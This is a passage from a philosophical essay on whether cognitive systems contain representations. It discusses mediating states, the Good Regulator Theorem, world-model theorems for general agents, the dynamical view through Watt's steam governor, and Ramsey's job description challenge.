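On the weakest view, even models built to show how little an agent needs inside it contain representations. Markman and Dietrich describe a robot that tells large cylinders from small ones by driving around them. The smaller the cylinder, the faster the robot's outside wheel must turn relative to its inside wheel. If the wheels are 10 cm apart and the inside wheel follows a circle with a radius of 10 cm, the outside wheel turns twice as fast as the inside wheel. If the radius is 40 cm, it turns only 1.25 times as fast. The robot measures its wheel speeds and needs no elaborate visual system. But the measured speeds carry information about the cylinder's size, and the robot uses them to classify the cylinder, so they count as mediating states.

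The inequality applies to the inner state as a whole, so it does not show that any one part of the state carries information. Suppose an agent has two units. The first is on or off at random. The second copies the first after a flash on the left and takes the opposite value after a flash on the right. Neither unit alone carries information about the side of the flash, because each is equally likely to be on or off whichever side it was. Together they carry a full bit, because they differ only after a flash on the right. A theorist therefore cannot use the inequality to infer from good behaviour that some particular cell or unit must stand for the relevant feature of the world.

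### Which theories escape

Behaviourism is an exception because it relates stimuli to responses without describing what happens in between. Markman and Dietrich say that accepting inner information is the minimum that separates cognitive science from behaviourism. The rats a behaviourist studies still have informative brain states, but her theory does not include them.

The inequality also does not imply that there are representations in theories of behaviour that is the same in all circumstances. I(B; E) is then zero, so the inner state only has to carry zero bits or more, which every state does. The same is true of a rhythm that runs by itself, as in the agent with the timer. And the inequality need not hold for a state if part of the environment's influence on behaviour bypasses it. For example, a gust of wind that pushes a bird sideways changes its path directly, so the path may carry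 information about the gust that is not in the bird's brain.

Even with these exceptions, the weakest view still finds representations in most of cognitive science. The inequality is a real result, because it would be false of an agent whose behaviour fitted its surroundings better than its inner states did, but it concerns only amounts of information. If someone reversed the wiring of the switch, so that x became negative after a flash on the right and positive after one on the left, x would still carry exactly one bit about the side of the flash. Mutual information does not distinguish a state that is always right from one that is always wrong, so it can't show that the state has content that can be true or false.

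### Why people stretch the word

One reason researchers keep such an easily satisfied definition, rather than reserve the word "representation" for something more interesting, is a widespread belief that cognition is the processing of representations. Cognitive science grew up in opposition to behaviourism, and its best-known early successes explained behaviour by inner states that stood for things. Many researchers came to treat such states as what defines their subject. On that view, an explanation of an ability without representations is either physiology or a return to behaviourism, and not a theory of cognition.

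Researchers have an incentive to find representations, because a model that has them counts as cognitive. A researcher whose model of reaching or walking contains nothing that obviously stands for anything can still call its variables representations. If enough people do this, the word comes to mean little more than "inner state that matters".

The policy also undermines the theory it was meant to protect, that minds work by means of representations. That theory is interesting because it could be wrong, but if nothing counts as cognition unless it involves representations, no discovery about cognition could count against it. Psychologists once equated the mind with consciousness in much the same way, and they learned more about perception and memory after they stopped. Cognitive science is better defined by the abilities it tries to explain, such as remembering, recognizing and planning,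 leaving open what explains them.

### Theorems about controllers

Some researchers have tried to prove that successful agents need internal models. Such a proof would be valuable because a model of the world sounds much richer than a state that carries some information. Thobani argues in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that the two results usually cited depend on definitions of "model" that cover almost anything.

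The older result is the Good Regulator Theorem, which Conant and Ashby published in 1970. A regulator with state R controls a system with state S, and the two together determine an outcome Z. Conant and Ashby counted a regulator as good if it minimized the entropy of Z, which is the uncertainty about the outcome. The simplest good regulators are those whose own state is least uncertain once S is known. Conant and Ashby proved that in these, R is a deterministic function of S, so each state of the system goes with exactly one state of the regulator. They then called R a model of S.

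Suppose a house has two identical heaters. When the house is cold, a regulator could toss a coin to decide which heater to switch on, or it could always use the one on the left. The house gets equally warm either way, but the coin toss adds needless uncertainty, so the regulator that always uses the same heater is preferable under the theorem. The theorem does not prove that every good regulator works this way. A "good" regulator can also produce an undesirable outcome, since one that reliably kept the house at 50 degrees would still make the outcome certain.

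In Thobani's golf counterexample, the outcome Z is whether the ball goes in, S is the hole's location, and R is the putter's angle, anywhere from 60 to 120 degrees. The ground happens to slope so that the ball always goes in. The simplest regulator then keeps the putter at one angle, say 63 degrees, wherever the hole is. This constant angle is still a deterministic function of the hole's location, so it is a model of that location by the theorem's standard, even though it carries no information about it. The standard is therefore weaker in one respect than the definition of a mediating state, which at least requires information.

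Nothing in the theorem supports the claim that the brain must build and use a model of its environment with which a person could imagine possible futures. Yet, as Thobani points out, Seligman and his co-authors cited it in 2013 as proof of this claim.

The second result, the Internal Model Principle, is a family of theorems from control theory, the mathematics of devices that regulate other devices. For example, a device might cancel a steady hum by producing the opposite sound. Once the cancellation is perfect, the device receives no error signal to guide it, but it must keep producing the sound. It therefore needs its own oscillator running at the frequency of the hum.

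Thobani discusses a general version that the control theorist W. M. Wonham published in 2018. It has a source of disturbances, a controller, and a "plant", which is the thing the controller is supposed to keep in good condition. There are four assumptions:

- The states of the controller and the plant are functions of the state of the source.
- While regulation is perfect, the full sequence of controller states would reveal the state in which the source started.
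- The system eventually settles into the set of good states, or at least approaches it.
- While the system is in a good state, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.

These assumptions imply that the controller has an "internal model" in the sense that it has its own rule for getting from each state to the next, and different states of the source always go with different states of the controller. The rule follows immediately from the assumptions, so the proof mainly has to establish the one-to-one match. The Good Regulator Theorem requires less than this, since a putter stuck at 63 degrees would satisfy the theorem but fail the one-to-one match.

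A bicycle with a suspension spring, however, meets both criteria and all four assumptions. Thobani treats the ground under the front wheel as the source of disturbances, the frame as the plant and the spring as the controller. The ground's state consists of its height and the change in height at the next step. The change halves at each step until it falls below 0.1, after which it is zero. For example, if the height starts at 0 and the first change is 0.4, the heights are 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, and then stay at 0.75. Each height produces a different spring length. Because the ground's states follow a rule, the spring's states do too.

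Yet the spring does not seem to be a model of the ground. It does not use its length to predict the next bump. If someone lifted the bicycle, the spring would not keep compressing and extending as if the ground were still there. All its information about the ground comes from its current contact with the ground.

The example is flawed because on level ground a real spring carries the same weight at any height, so it would return to the same length on a high road as on a low one. A defender of the principle could also exclude the spring by requiring that the source not affect the controller while regulation is perfect. Thobani has a second example to answer that reply. A rock lies on a shore where high and low waves alternate. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock permanently up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock to the seabed. The rock also contains a clock, in the form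 of a regular pattern of radiation. The rock's position and clock together determine the height of the wave at any later time, so one can group the rock's states to match the waves, even though the waves no longer touch it.

Thobani adds that a person could not use the rock to predict the waves, because the groups contain infinitely many states and need not have anything else in common. That is true in general but not in this case. A rock on the beach corresponds to a high wave at every even tick of the clock, and a rock on the seabed corresponds to a high wave at every odd one. A person who remembered this simple rule could use the rock to predict the waves. But the rock still does nothing with its states, and mappings like this one are easy to construct.

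Thobani suggests that a genuine model must make predictions that represent things in the world and that an agent can use to guide its behaviour. This requirement is sensible, but it defines a model in terms of representation, so a theorem about models in this sense would presuppose an account of what representations are.

### What general agents must contain

A newer theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), avoids the weakness of the golf example. The paper criticizes the Good Regulator Theorem for the same reason Thobani does, which is that the "model" could be a constant. It defines a world model as an approximation to the environment's transition probabilities, which are the chances of each possible next state given the current state and action. Someone with accurate transition probabilities could simulate the environment.

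The assumptions are that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the probabilities of moving between states never change, that at least two actions are possible, and that the agent always observes the state it is in. The agent follows a deterministic policy, so its history and goal together fix what it does. Goals can be sequences, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or choices between sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent is competent to depth n, with failure rate δ, if its chance of achieving each goal up to that depth is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

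The theorem says that anyone who can query such an agent's policy can recover each transition probability P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.7 each time the agent pushes it. The agent's first action commits it to betting either that the door will open at most r times in ten pushes or that it will open more than r times. When r is 6, the better bet is "more than 6", which wins with probability of about 0.65. When r is 7, the better bet is "at most 7", which wins with probability of about 0.62. A good agent therefore switches bets as r goes from 6 to 7, and an observer who sees where it switches can infer that the door opens about 70% of the time.

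The bound tightens as agents become more capable. For an event with probability 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 at depth 51 and about 0.0105 at depth 5,001. The bound is less informative for rare events. For an event with probability 0.01, the bound at depth 51 is about 0.021, twice the probability itself, so the agent may have learned almost nothing about that event.

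Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with low average error. But they also proved that if an agent's goals concern only what happens immediately after its first action, even a perfect policy reveals nothing about the probabilities, because the agent needs to know only which action is best, not how likely it is to work.

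The theorem is not trivial. Putters and springs do not satisfy its assumptions, and neither does an agent that always does the same thing. But Richens and colleagues say it proves only that a world model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses one to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. The observer carries out the procedure that extracts the probabilities, much as the forester reads the tree's rings.

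The proof requires the agent to be competent at only a small set of goals. For the door, an agent could have a routine for getting back to it and a memorized list of which bet to choose for each r. The observer would recover 0.7 from this agent just as well as from one that had estimated the probability and calculated the odds. The list contains the information and the agent uses it, so the list probably counts as a mediating state. The theorem doesn't settle whether the list's content is that the door opens 70% of the time or only instructions for betting. A list covering every goal would be impossibly long, which is a good reason to expect real agents to use something more compact, but that argument is separate from the theorem.

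*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends this result to agents that act partly at random and to environments they only partly observe, provided the failure rate is below one half. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The best policy in the proof makes one informed choice at the start and then moves at random, and Cifuentes notes that the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. The result fails if the goals concern only what the agent observes, since an agent that always sees the same thing need not know anything about the underlying world, and it may also fail if the agent has to hurry.

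People already cite the theorem for more than it proves. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites a 2025 proof of this kind as establishing that general-purpose agents need world models. That is correct if a world model is a set of probabilities that an observer could recover. But the paper is about building models that simulate an agent's environment, and the theorem does not prove that a general agent must run a simulation. "World model" is becoming as loose a term as "representation". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that people now apply it to predictive models, video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together.

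### Is the definition really too weak?

Markman and Dietrich anticipated the complaint that their definition was vacuous. They replied that most computer models in psychology and artificial intelligence do not meet it, because their data structures do not correspond to anything relevant in the program's surroundings. A program might contain the symbol "cup" without ever having had contact with a cup. They mentioned Rodney Brooks's robots as a possible exception, since these had sensors and moved around in the world.

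This shows that the definition excludes something, but not that it excludes the right things. A definition of "animal" that included every plant would be too broad even if it left out rocks. The cases they mention make the problem worse, because the definition gets them almost exactly backwards. It excludes programs that manipulate symbols, which are the standard examples of representational theories, and it admits the thermostat and Brooks's robots, even though the robots are famous as an attempt to do without representations.

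The reply is also less convincing now than it was in 2000. Most AI programs then worked on whatever their programmers typed in and had no effect on the source of their data. Many current systems act on their environment and respond to the results. A language model agent, for example, receives a goal, takes an action and uses the result to select the next one. Its internal states carry information about the environment and affect what it does there. By the four conditions, it has mediating states at least as clearly as a thermostat does, so it is no longer safe to claim that the vast majority of AI systems fail the test.

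### Three ways to respond

Thobani gives three options when a definition covers too much: find a stronger definition, drop the concept, or accept that the concept applies more widely than anyone thought.

Markman and Dietrich in effect accept the result. They hold that mediating states are everywhere, and that the interesting question is which of them endure, have parts or follow rules. This is a reasonable way to organize research, and it would end some pointless arguments. But it does not help with disputes such as whether infants represent other people's beliefs or merely keep track of those people's behaviour, since both sides posit mediating states. It also makes "this model contains representations" nearly uninformative about any model of adapted behaviour.

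Someone who drops the concept of representation can still describe the switch by its equation and say how many bits x carries, which is enough to predict everything the agent does. But they can no longer say that the switch is wrong. The equation applies equally to flips caused by noise and flips caused by a flash, and neither counts as a mistake in that description.

A stronger definition could keep that idea. Thobani's demand for usable predictions is one candidate. It would exclude the putter, the spring and the rock, but it might also exclude too much. A frog's bug detectors help it catch what is in front of it now, and they may not predict anything. Still, strengthening the definition seems the best of the three options, because the weak definition has a specific flaw. It requires a state to carry information and be useful, but does not determine what the state is about.

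On the weak view, the one-unit switch has representations. Its two resting states recur and accompany right and left turns. They carry information about the flashes, and the agent uses them to steer. Information also flows outward, because the agent's turns change which side the next flash will be on. The only doubtful condition is the one about goals, and it is easy to meet. If someone built the agent to stay near the lamps, then x is a mediating state.

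The state also has some of the optional properties. It persists after the flash, unlike that of the thermostat's strip, which changes with the temperature. The switch's two basins have a distinct boundary at 0, although Markman and Dietrich deny that attractor states are discrete because they say no such boundaries separate them. The state lacks other optional properties, since it has no parts that fill roles and the steering follows no stored rule. We can settle all this without knowing whether x is a report about the last flash or an instruction to turn, and the four conditions are equally compatible with both.

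## The dynamical view: explanation without representation

Markman and Dietrich assumed that advocates of dynamical models would accept mediating states, since the conditions for being one are so undemanding. Chemero (2001), in *Dynamical explanation and mental representations*, replied that this was wrong, because many of these advocates rejected representations altogether. They can accept that the states in their models carry information about the world and still deny that calling those states representations helps to explain what the system does. Tim van Gelder made the best-known case for this view in 1995, using a device that controls the speed of a steam engine as his main example.

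### Watt's governor

A steam engine that drives several machines should run at a steady speed, but its load changes whenever someone connects or disconnects a machine, and the heat from burning coal varies. James Watt dealt with this by adapting a mechanism already used in windmills. *The Watt Governor* (Leine, 2004) describes its parts. The engine's shaft turns a vertical spindle. Two hinged arms hang from the spindle, each with a metal ball at the end. When the spindle turns faster, the balls swing outward and upward. The rising arms close a throttle valve in the steam pipe, so less steam reaches the engine and it slows down. When the engine runs too slowly, the arms fall and open the valve.

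Let θ be the angle between an arm and the vertical, θ' the rate at which the angle changes, and θ'' the arm's angular acceleration. The motion of the arms then follows the equation

θ'' = (nω)² cosθ sinθ − (g/l) sinθ − rθ'

Here ω is the engine's speed and n is a gearing constant, so nω is the speed of the spindle. The length of the arms is l, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and r measures the friction at the hinges. The first term is the effect of the rotation, which swings the arms outward. The second is the effect of their weight, which pulls them down. The third is the effect of friction, which slows them in either direction.

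If the speed stays constant, the arms eventually come to rest. The friction term is then zero and the other two balance, which gives

cosθ = g / (l(nω)²)

With arms of 0.5 m and a spindle speed of 6 radians per second, or about 57 turns a minute, the cosine is 9.81/(0.5 × 36) = 0.545 and the angle is about 57°. At 8 radians per second it is about 72°. Below about 4.4 radians per second the cosine would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible, so the arms hang straight down. The angle is zero at all of these low speeds, so it carries no information about which of them the engine is running at.

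A full description also needs an equation for the engine. In a simple version, the flywheel's acceleration is proportional to the steam's turning force minus the load's resistance, and the steam's force falls as θ rises. Each equation therefore contains a variable whose change the other describes. Together, the equations imply that the governor doesn't hold the speed perfectly constant. A heavier load needs more steam, so the arms must settle lower to keep the valve further open, and they settle lower only if the engine runs a little more slowly.

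### When the speed changes

The resting formula pairs each speed above the threshold with one angle, but it holds only when the arms are at rest. Suppose the spindle is turning at 6 radians per second with the arms at 57°, and the speed suddenly jumps to 8 and stays there. (A real flywheel would take longer to speed up, and the governor would soon slow it down again. Holding the speed at 8 makes it easier to see what the arms do.)

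Immediately after the jump, the arms are still at 57° but accelerating upward at about 12.8 radians per second squared. Without friction, they would reach 72° about a fifth of a second later, moving fast enough to swing up to about 86° before falling back. Friction reduces the overshoot and eventually brings the arms to rest at 72°.

Someone who used the resting formula to work out the speed from the angle would therefore get it wrong. At the start she would conclude that the speed was still 6, and at 86° that it was about 17, more than twice the true speed. In a working engine the load and the steam keep changing, so the arms are rarely completely at rest.

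### Van Gelder's case against representation

Van Gelder compared Watt's device with an imaginary governor that works by computation. It measures the speed of the flywheel and compares the result with the desired speed. If the two differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates how much the pressure should change, works out the corresponding valve setting, adjusts the valve, and starts again. This machine plainly has representations, since it has to store a number for the speed to compare it with the desired speed. It also divides the job into subtasks and does them in order. Van Gelder thought these features normally come together.

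Watt's governor has no stored numbers and no sequence of steps. Its arms move as the engine turns, and the valve moves with the arms. Yet it regulates the engine's speed, just as a computational governor would. Van Gelder called it a landmark for models of cognition because it offered an alternative to computation, and one of the main arguments for the computational approach had been that nobody could imagine what else cognition might be.

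He did not rest his case on steam engines alone. In a later defence of the dynamical approach he described Scott Kelso's work on people who wag both index fingers at the same rate. At low speeds, people can easily keep the fingers in step or make them alternate. As they speed up, the alternating pattern breaks down and they fall into step. Let φ be how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. In its simplest form, the model is

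φ' = −a sinφ − 2b sin2φ

When φ is 0 the fingers are in step, and when it is 180° they alternate. A small disturbance to the alternating pattern grows at the rate a − 4b, so the pattern is stable only while b/a is greater than 1/4. The model assumes that b/a falls as the fingers move faster, and when it drops below 1/4, the fingers fall into step. The in-step pattern is stable at every speed, which explains why people don't switch back at the same point when they slow down. Nothing in the explanation stands for the fingers, and φ is just a relation between them.

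Even so, van Gelder did not claim that dynamical systems never have representations. In the introduction that he and Port wrote for their 1995 collection, they said that attractors, trajectories and parameter settings could all have a representational role. About the governor he was firmer. He took a representation to be a state that stands in for some other state of affairs, thanks to a general representational scheme, and so helps the system behave appropriately. He denied that the arm angle is such a state, for four reasons:

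- The usual explanations of the governor never mention representations, and describing the angle as one adds nothing to them.
- The angle may correlate with the engine's speed, but correlation isn't enough for representation.
- The correlation fails except when the speed is steady.
- The angle and the speed are always determining each other, and this relation is subtler than that of one thing standing for another.

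### The angle as a stand-in for the valve

Bechtel answered that the angle of the governor's arms does represent the flywheel's speed. He analyses representation as a three-part relation, in which one state carries information about another for a consumer that uses that information. In the governor, the consumer is the valve. He agrees that correlation isn't enough for representation, but thinks the valve's use of the angle supplies what is missing.

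Bechtel supports this by dividing the machine into parts that work on different principles. Steam pressure and the resistance of the load set the speed of the flywheel, centrifugal force raises the arms, and a mechanical linkage moves the valve. The flywheel's speed cannot directly open or close the valve, so Watt added the arms to turn the speed into something the linkage could use. In Bechtel's view, anyone who overlooks this does not understand why the governor works.

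This explains well why the arms are there, but the governor is a loop, and the analysis seems to apply to other parts of it too. The valve opening carries information about the arm angle, and the steam reaching the flywheel depends on that opening. The flywheel's speed carries information about how far open the valve has been, and the arms respond to that speed. If carrying information for the next part were all that mattered, every part of the loop would represent the part before it. Bechtel can reply that the valve's job is to regulate the speed, while the arms' job is not to detect the valve's position. But then what counts as a representation depends largely on the purposes for which Watt built the machine.

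It is also unclear why the angle should represent the flywheel's speed rather than the load. A heavier load makes the arms settle lower, so someone who knows the steam pressure can work out the load from the resting angle. The governor also adjusts the steam to suit the load. The flywheel's speed acts on the arms more directly than the load does, but the spindle's speed acts on them more directly still.

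Bechtel has a better answer to the objection about correlation away from equilibrium. Any effect may lag behind its cause, and most people who believe in representations think that they can be inaccurate. He borrows an example from Ruth Millikan, who held that a representation need never correlate with what it represents. An instrument built to detect radiation leaks might give only false alarms because no leak ever occurs, but those alarms would still be about leaks. Similarly, a slow thermometer moved from hot water to cold will give the wrong reading for a while, but nobody concludes that it has stopped measuring temperature.

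The arms at 86° would then represent the speed as 17 when it is really 8. This is a mistake only if the resting formula is the right way to interpret the angle, and the linkage does not use any formula. It sets the valve to the opening that goes with 86°. A large enough lag is still a fault relative to the governor's job, because a valve that responds to an outdated angle can let in too much or too little steam and make the engine speed up and slow down repeatedly.

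Van Gelder considered the mutual dependence of angle and speed his deepest reason for denying that the angle represents the speed. Bechtel saw no reason why a state could not stand in for something that it also helps to change. For example, a driver's impression of her speed affects how hard she presses the pedal, which changes her speed and then her impression. This loop does not make it less plausible that her impression represents her speed. Van Gelder might say that "represents" is too crude a word for so continuous a relation, and that the two equations describe it better. They do, but this is a point about explanation, and it leads back to his claim that representations add nothing to the explanation.

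Van Gelder and Bechtel both said that a representation stands in for something else, but their disagreement may come partly from understanding "stands in" differently. Van Gelder took the idea from the philosopher John Haugeland, who introduced stand-ins as a way of coping with things that are not always present. On this view, the arms do not need to stand in for the speed, because the turning spindle constantly acts on them. Bechtel requires only that the valve use the angle in place of the speed, which it cannot use directly.

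### What is left to explain once the equations are known?

Chemero distinguished the claim that systems like the governor contain no representations from the claim that we can explain them without mentioning representations. He concluded that the first is probably false, because the arm angle meets a reasonable functional definition of representation. But he thought the second might be true. Anyone who has the equations, the starting state and the load can calculate what the governor will do, so he asked what one would learn by being told that the angle also represents the speed.

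Someone could answer that a representational description helps with questions that the equations leave open. The equations describe how the arms move but not why Watt included them. A representational description can also apply to machines with different equations. For example, another engine could have an electrical sensor that produces a voltage proportional to the engine's speed, which controls a motor that turns the valve. The equations for this system contain no arm angle, gravity or hinge friction. But like Watt's governor, it has an internal state that varies with the engine's speed and controls the valve.

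Chemero could accept all this and still see no need for the word "represents". Engineers say that both machines use negative feedback, so a rise in speed sets off changes that lower it again. They can add that the arms are there because they are part of the feedback path. The representational description is more attractive if "sensor" and "measurement" already imply that one state represents another, but the two sides disagree about whether they do.

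One reply tries to show that a representational account can match the precision of the dynamical one. Nielsen argued in 2010 that a vague statement such as "the angle represents the speed" could never add to a precise equation, and proposed a more detailed one. Solving the governor's equation for the speed gives

nω = √[(θ'' + rθ' + (g/l) sinθ) / (sinθ cosθ)]

On this account the speed corresponds to the angle together with its rate of change and its acceleration. In the example above, immediately after the jump, θ is 57°, θ' is 0 and θ'' is 12.8. The top of the fraction is then 12.8 + 16.4 = 29.2 and the bottom is 0.457, so the formula gives the correct spindle speed, √64 = 8. It also gives 8 when the arms are at 86°. So van Gelder was right that the angle alone does not match the speed when the speed changes, but the angle, its rate of change and its acceleration together do match it as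 long as the arms are off the vertical.

This answers the objection about correlation more fully than Bechtel did, but it's less clear that it answers Chemero. One can use the same method to find precise correspondences in things that represent nothing. Much the same kind of equation describes a shop sign swinging in the wind, and someone could calculate the wind's force from the sign's angle, velocity and acceleration. The sign does not represent the wind to anything, because nothing uses its motion.

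The governor has a consumer, the valve, but it poses a problem for Nielsen's formula. With a rigid linkage, the valve's opening at any moment depends only on the arms' angle. If two governors have their arms at 57°, one pair at rest and the other accelerating upward, their valves are equally open even though their engines are running at different speeds. Nielsen stressed that a correlation matters only if the system can use it, and the valve can use the angle but not the more exact information in the arms' acceleration.

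Nielsen came to doubt that the two kinds of account were rivals and preferred to speak of a dynamical account of the governor's representational structure. Zednik (2011) similarly holds that some dynamical explanations also describe mechanisms and may leave room for representations. He adds that dynamical explanations may be uniquely able to describe parts that continuously affect one another. Bechtel too thinks that many systems with feedback have mechanistic explanations, which describe the parts and what each one does. He contrasts these with explanations that derive an event from a general law, as one might derive a gas's temperature from its pressure and volume, and thinks some dynamical models are of this second kind.

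Someone can accept the governor's equation and still say that the angle represents the speed. But Chemero's question remains a good one. For the governor, the representationalist can answer only that calling the angle a representation is a convenient way to say what the arms are for, and an engineer can say that without using that term.

### Things that are absent or abstract

The governor may also be too easy a case. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued in 1994 that examples of behaviour without representation come mainly from problems in which the relevant part of the world is present and acts on the system directly. They called other problems "representation-hungry". Some involve things that are absent, do not exist or have not happened, such as next year's holiday or the train someone would have caught if she had left earlier. Others involve things that are present, but the relevant property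 has no simple physical mark. For example, a violin, a banknote and a rare stamp may all be valuable, though they look and feel nothing alike, while a forged banknote looks almost exactly like a real one.

The argument from absence goes roughly like this:

1. People's behaviour often fits things that they cannot currently perceive. Someone goes to the right drawer for the keys she left there this morning.
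2. The keys cannot guide her directly, because they are out of sight.
3. So something inside her that depends on where she left them must guide her instead.
4. That inner state stands in for the location of the keys.

The argument about abstract properties is similar. A person who picks out valuable objects responds to their value rather than their colour or shape, so she has to treat some very different objects alike and some very similar ones differently. Clark and Toribio inferred that some inner state must correspond to the abstract property, and that later processes can then respond to this state.

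Jan Degenaar and Erik Myin objected in 2014 that such cases cannot decide whether cognition involves representations. The third step shows that the morning's events left a lasting change that affects what the person does later, but not that this change has content. Many lasting changes have none. A rower's callus forms because of past rubbing, lasts after the rowing stops and protects the hand the next time, but it doesn't represent the oar. Whether the trace of the keys is any different depends on whether she needed a representation to deal with the keys when they were in front of her. If she didn't, the keys being out of sight does not explain why she would need one now.

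The objection also has some force against the argument about value. A system could link each valuable object to the right response separately, as a list would, without any inner state common to all of them. But this becomes implausible when people use the same property in many ways. Someone who learns that an old violin is valuable may insure it, lock it away and stop lending it to her nephew. A single state that affects all these decisions would explain the changes more simply than a separate link for each, and would explain why they all reverse if the violin turns out to be a copy.

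Degenaar and Myin's point works best for simple memories, because a past event affected the person and could have left a trace. Plans and false beliefs are harder to explain this way. If a man digs for treasure that nobody ever buried, no treasure has left a trace in him. Traces of maps and stories could have led him there, but to explain why he digs in this spot and would stop if he found a chest, we naturally mention what he believes is there. A dynamicist can hope to replace that explanation with a better one, but the governor provides little help. Bechtel is more cautious. He thinks the dynamicists have done well to make people ask, case by case, whether such high-level representations are needed, and that many tasks that seem to require them may not.

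### The switch after the flash

The one-unit switch lies somewhere between the governor and the person looking for her keys. The governor's arms drop soon after the engine stops, but the switch keeps its state after the flash ends, so the agent's behaviour then depends on a flash that is no longer present.

This makes van Gelder's reasons apply less well. The switch does lag, since x takes time to cross zero after a flash begins, and until then the agent keeps turning the way it was. But once x has settled, its sign keeps matching the side of the flash exactly, whereas the angle of the governor's arms stops matching the engine's speed whenever the speed changes. Mutual dependence is also less of a problem. The agent's turns affect which side the next flash will be on, but not the side of the last one. If x is about the last flash, then x and the flash do not continuously determine each other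 as the arm angle and engine speed do.

The complaint that representation adds nothing applies just as well as before. The equation for x predicts the agent's turns, and someone who knows the present value of x and the later inputs gains nothing by also knowing where the last flash was. A representationalist who wanted an equally precise account could follow Nielsen and solve the equation for the input:

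I = artanh(x + x') − 2x

Here x' is the rate at which x changes, and artanh is the inverse of tanh. When the unit is at rest in either the upper or the lower state, x' is zero and the formula gives I = 0. This is correct, because there is no light now. But the agent turns different ways in the two states because the last flash came from different sides. The formula recovers only the unit's present input, so it misses the side of the last flash, which shows up only in which of the two attractors the unit has reached. An exact formula that links a state to something outside the system can therefore pick out something other than what explains the system's behavior.

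For Clark and Toribio, the absence of the flash is what matters. The light cannot steer the agent after it has gone out, so x has to do it. Degenaar and Myin would answer that this makes x only a lasting effect of the flash. Few people would say that a wall switch represents the last push, even though the switch stays where it was pushed, its position carries information about that push, and the lamp depends on that position.

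The lamp and the agent still differ. The lamp works equally well whether a finger or a falling picture pushed the switch up. But if the agent is supposed to reach the light and noise has flipped x, turning right will take it the wrong way. Closing the valve is likewise the wrong response for the governor if the engine isn't running too fast. So the flash's absence is not what makes x seem capable of being wrong.

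## The structural view: a representation must share the structure of its object

Chemero asked what anyone learns about the governor by hearing that its arm angle represents the engine's speed. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey asked a similar question about cognitive science as a whole. He concluded that theories on which the mind manipulates symbols usually have a good answer, while connectionist theories usually don't. Many philosophers who disagree with him about networks rely on an idea he used to defend symbols, that a representation works like a map. It has the same structure as the thing it represents, and the system depends on that shared structure when it acts.

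### The job description challenge

The book's opening chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, explains the question with an example. A biologist claims that an organ contains a pump, but when her colleagues ask how it pumps, she says only that it absorbs a chemical. A pump has to move something from one place to another, so her answer describes a sponge rather than a pump. Similarly, someone who calls a brain state a representation should be able to explain what the state does that makes it one. Ramsey calls this the job description challenge.

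An account of representation can fail by not explaining how anything comes to represent something else. A road sign represents a bend because drivers read it, but a theory of the mind that puts a reader inside the head must then explain how that reader understands signs. An account can also fail, as the weakest definitions do, by counting almost anything as a representation.

The challenge is to explain what makes a state serve as a representation, which is a separate question from what fixes its content. The Earth's magnetism explains why the position of a compass needle is about north. But the compass serves as a representation because a hiker uses it to find her way, and someone could understand the magnetism without knowing this. Ramsey thinks scientists can leave the question of content to philosophers for a while, but they have no reason to call their theory representational until they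 can explain how its states serve as representations.

Ramsey has no exact test for a good answer. He asks whether the state does something that we would ordinarily recognize as representing. He answers the objection that scientists can define their terms as they like by imagining a theory on which "representations" cause most diseases. These turn out to be ordinary viruses and bacteria, which explain the diseases, but not by representing anything. The reply is convincing, but relying on ordinary judgement causes trouble when people's judgements differ.

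### Four notions of representation

Ramsey sorts the representations in scientific theories by the job they are supposed to do:

- An input-output representation is something that a component of a system takes in or produces, when we can't say what the component does without saying what its inputs and outputs stand for.
- A structural representation is part of an inner model of something, which the system uses in dealing with that thing.
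- A receptor is a state that some condition reliably causes and that then triggers a response.
- A tacit representation is knowledge that lies in how a whole system is set up, such as the weights of a network.

He thinks input-output and structural representations pass the test and are typical of classical theories. Receptors and tacit representations, which he finds in connectionism and neuroscience, fail it.

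One example of the input-output notion is a machine that computes 4 × 6 by adding 6 four times. It contains an adder, and because adding is an operation on numbers, this explanation of how the machine multiplies works only if the adder's inputs and outputs stand for numbers. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, objects that the point of dividing a task into simpler ones is to reach components that no longer deal with the original subject matter. The switches that make up the adder don't deal with numbers, but the adder still has to add them.

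Ramsey argues against tacit representations on the ground that weights merely dispose a network to settle into certain patterns of activity, and a glass that is disposed to break when dropped doesn't represent breaking. Morgan answers that a symbol in an ordinary computer may also be scattered across memory, and is that symbol only because of how the processor reads it. So knowledge doesn't have to be stored in one place to be represented. The processor can still fetch one symbol without the rest, whereas in most networks nothing fetches a single item of knowledge from the weights.

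### Are hidden units only receptors?

Researchers have often decided what a hidden unit represents by finding the inputs that excite it most. Neuroscientists use the same method when they call cells edge detectors or face detectors. Ramsey argues that this method shows only that the unit is a receptor. The infrared sensor in an automatic tap responds to hands and turns the water on. The handle of an ordinary tap does the same job, and nobody thinks it represents a hand.

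Dretske tried to strengthen the notion by requiring that the system use the state because it correlates with a certain condition. Ramsey replies with the example of someone who plants a tree where its shadow will keep her cool at a certain time of day. She relies on the link between the shadow and the sun's position to get shade, not to find out where the sun is. If she also used the shadow as a sundial, it would represent the time. Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, gives the example of a gun's firing pin. If the pin is touching the bullet, someone has probably pulled the trigger. Guns have firing pins because of this link, but the pin does not represent the trigger.

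Ramsey concludes that connectionist theories are less representational than their authors claim. He compares their representations to the solid spheres of ancient astronomy, which carried the stars around the Earth. Copernicus kept the spheres, though his theory no longer needed them, because it had the Earth turn instead. On Ramsey's view, connectionism may still be true, in which case the mind may work largely without representations.

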